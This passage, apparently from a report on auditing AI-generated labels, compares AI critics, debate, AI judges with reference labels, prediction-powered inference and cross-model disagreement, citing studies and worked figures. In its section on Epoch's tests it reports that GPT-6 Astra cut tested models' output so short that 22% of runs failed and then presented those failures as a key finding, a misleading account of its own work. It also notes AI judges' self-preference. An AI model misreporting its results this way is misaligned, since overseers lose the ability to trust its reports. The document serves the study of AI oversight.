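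Most practical value judgments also depend on facts, and the model may well have more accurate information about those than the auditor. An auditor may prefer one medical plan to another without knowing that it involves a dangerous combination of drugs. A single "better" or "worse" label doesn't show whether the model's answer and the auditor's differ over facts or values, so it helps to split the label in two. The auditor can look up whether the drugs interact, and then ask patients how they weigh the risk against the benefit.

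### Work on which people are still ahead

A labeling model that knows more than an auditor about one subject may know less about another, even if it leads on general tests. Epoch AI tested this on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human employees. In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

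The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's chart style to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer's version was clean and simple. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

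A successor model trained on labels from that experiment would learn that the tested models could not answer questions they might have answered easily. An auditor no better than GPT-6 Astra at those questions could still notice the problem by opening a few of the failed runs and seeing that the output had been cut off.

Newer models still fall short of Epoch's standard for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met it, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. But Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Models can therefore do some tasks within a job but not others, and the range of tasks they can do is growing.

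These tests favor people, since Epoch's staff defined what counted as good work. The Princeton experiment has a similar weakness. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, but the Princeton team acknowledges that these reviewers knew an AI had written the versions and may have preferred their own approach.

Both sets of tests also measured how well models produce work, and a model might judge a research plan better than it can write one. But AI judges have their own biases. Choi and colleagues list self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own output, among the biases that can substantially influence their decisions. A labeling model with this bias would systematically rank its own drafts above better human ones. Other AI judges might make the same error, but a person who compared the two drafts without knowing who wrote them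 could catch it.

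## What can make up for expertise the auditor lacks?

The best substitute for expertise is a check whose result does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as running a program or looking up a public record. For the many labels that can't be checked this way, AI critics, AI judges and second models can help, but each can miss the labeling model's errors if it makes the same ones.

### Labels that anyone can check

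| What settles the label | Main cost | Systematic errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof that a computer verifies | Translating the claim into a formal language | Formal statements that differ from the original claim |
| Running the code | Writing tests | Faults on inputs that no test covers |
| A measurement | Equipment and time | A bias in the instrument |
| A later outcome | Waiting | Cases whose outcome nobody sees |

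Once such a check exists, it can often cover every label instead of a sample, which removes sampling error but not the errors in the last column. A program that fails only on 29 February, for example, will pass every test that uses another date. Outcomes can also fail to reveal wrong labels. If engineers replace every part that a model labels as about to fail, they never learn which of those labels were false alarms.

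The false labels in case B are easy to check this way. An auditor who knows nothing about politics can compare each label about a public office with a current official list.

The error rate on labels the auditor can check may not hold for the rest, even if the auditor checks every label they can. Suppose 40% of a million labels are checkable and 0.2% of those are false, while 3% of the others are false. Applying the 0.2% rate to the whole set would give an estimate of 2,000 false labels, but the actual number would be 18,800.

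There is reason to expect fewer errors in labels that a program can check than in those it can't. Developers can train a model with automatic rewards wherever a program can check the answer, so training corrects more of its mistakes on those tasks. Checkable questions also tend to have short, definite answers. And a model that could recognise which labels a program will check might be careful only with those. Comparing the two error rates requires reference labels for the uncheckable part, and an expert has to provide them.

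### AI critics

An AI critic reads a labeled example and points to a possible mistake, which the auditor then confirms or rejects. This helps if confirming a flaw takes less skill than finding it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports a large gap of this kind. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old, weak model, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques matched those of the much stronger GPT-5.4. The paper treated GPT-5.4's verdicts as correct, however, so any mistake the two models shared counted as a success.

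Critics differ in what they catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran them through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Omissions matter for labels too, since missing labels were the most common error in the audit of agent skills.

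Litvak did not count false alarms, which are the main drawback of using several critics. Suppose three critics each independently catch 70% of false labels and wrongly flag 5% of true ones. In 1,000 labels with 10 false ones, a single critic would give the auditor about 7 real errors and 50 false alarms. All three together would give almost 10 real errors and 141 false alarms, which is no improvement for an auditor who cannot tell errors from false alarms.

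*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false flags on astrophysics and machine learning papers that contained no planted errors. A panel judged 3% of the frontier systems' general criticisms to be clearly false, compared with 30% of criticisms of the mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These critics were therefore least reliable on the points a non-expert would find hardest to check. Tests with planted errors, like those Dong and colleagues gave their experts, could show whether a critic raises an auditor's detection rate.

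What the auditor sees from the critic also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared several kinds of help for people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the people were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

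The researchers then showed different parts of the fact-checker's work to people judging these sentences. Search results and quoted passages raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and did not lower it where the fact-checker was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where it was right, but significantly lowered accuracy where it was wrong. A majority vote among people shown the search results and quotes brought overall accuracy on the 280 sentences to 91.3%.

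About three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that this method never sends to a person. The fact-checker was wrong on about 236 sentences, about 125 of them outside the 280, and people using the quotes got about 43 more wrong. The fact-checker had been fairly confident about those 125, as a labeling model would be in case B.

In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, the search results and quotes no longer helped. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they would have been alone. The specialists in the DeepFact study did benefit from reading an AI agent's reasons, perhaps because they knew enough to reject bad ones.

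### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. The auditor then only needs to judge which side made the stronger argument.

Hearing both sides seems to help most when the model is wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question an OpenAI chatbot from 2023 about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, and the chatbot's answer was right on three of them. After the conversation, people were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the chatbot's answer.

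Half of the participants had first read the chatbot's arguments for both options. This made no significant difference overall, but those people were more accurate on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. They were also slower to move towards its answer in general. In an audit where 99% of labels are true, this caution could catch more false labels but also raise many more false alarms. In a second experiment, people who researched the chatbot's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

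*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, with 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. Each question came with one true and one false statement, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. In one group, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different statement, with three turns each of up to 100 words. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and people could ask it questions.

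| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI argues for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AIs debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two AIs debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Two AIs debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant. But the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so part of its gain may reflect people giving up a false belief without learning the truth. Judging by the percentages, that group had about 92 people, so the 95% interval for its final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%. Combining the judges' separate votes helped, but having them discuss the question after the debate did not.

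Accuracy of 57.6% is far too low to estimate a rare error rate. If people were equally accurate on true and false labels, it would take about 650,000 checks to tell a 1% error rate from zero using their verdicts alone. Debate makes more sense for disputed labels, where the numbers of true and false labels are closer to equal. An organiser can also improve accuracy by keeping only confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues kept only the 28% of judgments in the pooled debate data with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%.

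Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Even a good judge can choose the wrong answer if neither debater has the relevant fact. In case B, two debaters trained on outdated text would have no evidence for the current office holder, and the one arguing for the previous holder could cite years of news reports.

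### Correcting an AI judge with reference labels

A second AI model can judge all million labels for much less than people would charge, but the share it marks as false is not a reliable estimate of the error rate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that AI judges systematically overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves. A judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

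Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses a few reference labels to correct for this. Let J be 1 if the judge marks a label as false and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if the label really is false and 0 otherwise. The judge checks N labels, and people establish T for a separate random sample of n labels, which the judge also checks. The estimator is

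estimated error rate = average of J over the N labels + average of (T − J) over the n labels

Suppose the judge marks 3.1% of a million labels as false. In a sample of 1,000, it marks 32 as false, while people find that 12 are. The judge's figure was 2 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 3.1% − 2.0% = 1.1%. However biased the judge is, the estimate is right on average, because the amount subtracted equals, on average, the judge's rate minus the true error rate.

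The variance of the estimate is

Var(J)/N + Var(T − J)/n

With a million AI verdicts, the first term is tiny. The second is small only if the judge is nearly always right. Suppose 1% of labels are false, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of true labels. T − J then has about twice the variance of T, because false alarms outnumber real errors. The auditor would need about twice as many reference labels as without the judge for the same precision.

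A weight between 0 and 1 on the judge's contribution solves that problem:

estimated error rate = average of T over the n labels + weight × (average of J over the N labels − average of J over the n labels)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimator. With the best weight, the judge never makes the estimate less precise. If there are far more AI verdicts than reference labels, each reference label is worth

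1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones, where ρ is the correlation between T and J. For the judge in this example, the best weight is about 0.3 and each reference label is worth 1.4, so the auditor needs 27% fewer of them. With too few reference labels, the auditor may choose the weight badly and save less.

### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much such a correction can save. Let A be the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the truth, and b the accuracy of the model that it judges. If

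0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

then ρ² is at most one half. No unbiased correction can then cut the number of reference labels by more than half, even with unlimited AI verdicts.

A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. Let p be the labeling model's error rate. The judge either catches or misses each false label, so

caught + missed = p

The judge's own errors are the false labels it misses and its false alarms. If it is no more accurate than the labeling model, then

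missed + false alarms ≥ p

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that there are at least as many false alarms as caught false labels, so at least half of the judge's flags are wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the best such judge would catch every false label and wrongly flag an equal number of true ones. It would flag 2% of all labels, and its verdict would not distinguish the false half from the true half. The remaining variance would be 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, about half of the 0.0099 without a judge.

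The theorem assumes that the people checking draw their sample uniformly at random, that the verdicts are yes or no, and that the correction is unbiased and uses only the verdicts. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, though only for prediction-powered inference. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the judge is no better at recognising a correct answer than the other model is at producing one. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the other model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε.

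In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, AI judges could save less than half of the reference labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B. A judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to this saving, because a highly accurate judge can still save none.

The theorem applies directly to estimating the error rate of labels with two possible values, because such an audit measures the labeling model's accuracy. It does not limit how well a judge can find individual false labels, and it does not apply if the auditor checks flagged labels at a higher rate than unflagged ones. With the judge in the earlier example and the best division of checks between the two groups, 1,000 reference labels would be as informative as about 5,000 random ones. To choose that division, the auditor would need to know roughly how common errors are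 in each group. Dorner and colleagues found that even with a stratified sample, adding prediction-powered inference rarely cut the number of reference labels needed by more than half.

The limit can also fail within a single group. In case B's affected subject, half the labels are false, so a judge with more recent training text could easily be more accurate than the labeling model. If the judge were wrong on 5% of those labels, each reference label in that subject would be worth about five without the judge.

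None of this helps if the reference labels are wrong. Suppose the judge correctly flags all 10,000 false labels in case B, but the auditor has the same outdated information as the labeling model and considers them true. The correction will treat the judge's flags as false alarms and subtract them, giving an estimated error rate of about zero.

### When a judge costs more than it saves

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues tested how often an AI judge saves human labels. Eight models answered benchmark questions, and each then judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For each pair, they compared the number of human labels needed to measure accuracy directly with the number needed to calibrate the judge to the same precision.

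Using an AI judge saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where a direct audit needed 1.45 times as many human labels as an audit with the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but an audit using it as the judge would have needed four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

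Even these figures favor the judge, because they assume AI verdicts are free and unlimited and leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate the judge. When the researchers included the price of AI verdicts, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair.

However, Choi and colleagues used the correction formula for a fallible auditor, not prediction-powered inference, and the choice matters when errors are rare. With the judge that catches 90% of false labels and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, the formula would require 2.6 times as many human labels as a direct audit, while weighted prediction-powered inference would require 27% fewer than a direct audit. Some of the 50 unsuccessful pairs might therefore have saved human labels with prediction-powered inference.

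Allowing a small bias helps somewhat. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) kept the judge's estimated error rates within limits set by the human labels. This lowered the average squared error of the final estimate by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they also grouped examples by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels.

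A developer who only needs to accept or reject a batch can apply the judge's error rates to the acceptance limit instead. If the limit is 3% false labels, the judge in the example should flag 4.6% of a batch exactly at the limit:

0.90 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.046

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) then lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates, so that bad batches seldom pass. Whether the method beats human checks alone depends on how good the judge is. In a comparison that used 100 human labels and 10,000 AI verdicts, the method did much worse than it would have with exact knowledge of the judge's error rates.

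### Bias in preference labels

Preference labels have an additional problem, because a judge's taste can look just like a difference in quality. Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1 between the answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The long answer might be better by 1, or the two might be equally good and the judge might add 1 for length.

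Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone cannot show whether an AI judge favors longer answers because they are better or because it is biased toward length. If x measures an answer's length and c the judge's preference for length, adding d × x to every answer's quality and subtracting d from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. In 48 sets of real AI verdicts, collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about how much of the effect came from quality and how much from bias. Software that claims to remove length bias from such data relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. When better answers are longer, the correction can remove true differences in quality.

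Developers can check whether a judge favors length itself by showing it the same content in a short and a long version, since any consistent preference must then come from the presentation. They can also test a correction for length on a few trusted labels before using it. In 6,000 simulated decisions with at least 10 trusted labels each, no harmful correction passed this test. Of the fifteen judges, five cheap ones became much better at choosing the best answers when corrected for length, but the correction made no difference for frontier models.

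### Disagreement between models of different families

If two models have different training data, one may know what the other gets wrong. In March 2026, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested two cheap ways to measure disagreement. The second model reads the first model's answer without writing one of its own. Perplexity measures how improbable the second model finds the answer:

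perplexity = exp(−average of ln(p))

where p is the probability that the second model gives to each word or piece of a word. For four pieces with a probability of 0.5 each, the perplexity is 2. If one of them has a probability of 0.001 instead, it rises to 9.5. A model trained after 2018 would probably give "Jacob Zuma" a low probability as the name of South Africa's current president. The other measure, entropy, is how uncertain the second model is about what should come at each position.

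The table shows how often each method rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The middle column shows the better of the two measures. The last column comes from pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points.

| Task | First model's own uncertainty | Second model reads the answer | Second model writes its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
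| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 73% | 76% |
| TriviaQA, with a passage to read | 73% | 74% | 78% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 58% | 62% | 90% |

Reading the answer helped most on MMLU, where the first model was often confident and wrong. There, checkers of similar size from different model families worked as well as much stronger ones. On TriviaQA, stronger checkers did better, because a checker of the same size often lacked the same facts. As the last column shows, the method ranked 90% of pairs correctly on school mathematics but 76% on MMLU, so testing it only on checkable tasks can overstate how well it works elsewhere.

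Asking the second model whether the answer was right barely beat guessing, at 51% to 60%. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The second model was always at least as accurate as the first, so the results do not show whether a weaker model can check a stronger one. The method already failed for one pair with nearly equal accuracy on TriviaQA, where perplexity scored 42%, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 85%.

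Models often make the same errors, which an auditor cannot find by looking for disagreement between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The figure was 99.9% for two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer.

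A model's confidence does not make up for expertise the auditor lacks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently across repeated attempts. The sample is too small to reliably estimate how often this happens.

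When labels have only two possible values, two models that are both wrong about an example always agree, so comparing their labels misses every error they share. Suppose the labeling model is wrong on 1% of a million labels and the second model on 5%. If their errors are independent, the models will disagree on 59,000 labels, and 500 false labels will go undetected. If the second model shares half of the labeling model's errors, they will disagree on 50,000 labels, and 5,000 false ones will go undetected. In both cases, as with a less accurate auditor, most of the disagreements are the second model's mistakes.

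In case B, the age of the second model's information matters more than which company made the model. A newer version of the labeling model, or even the same version with a current list of office holders, could expose the false labels.
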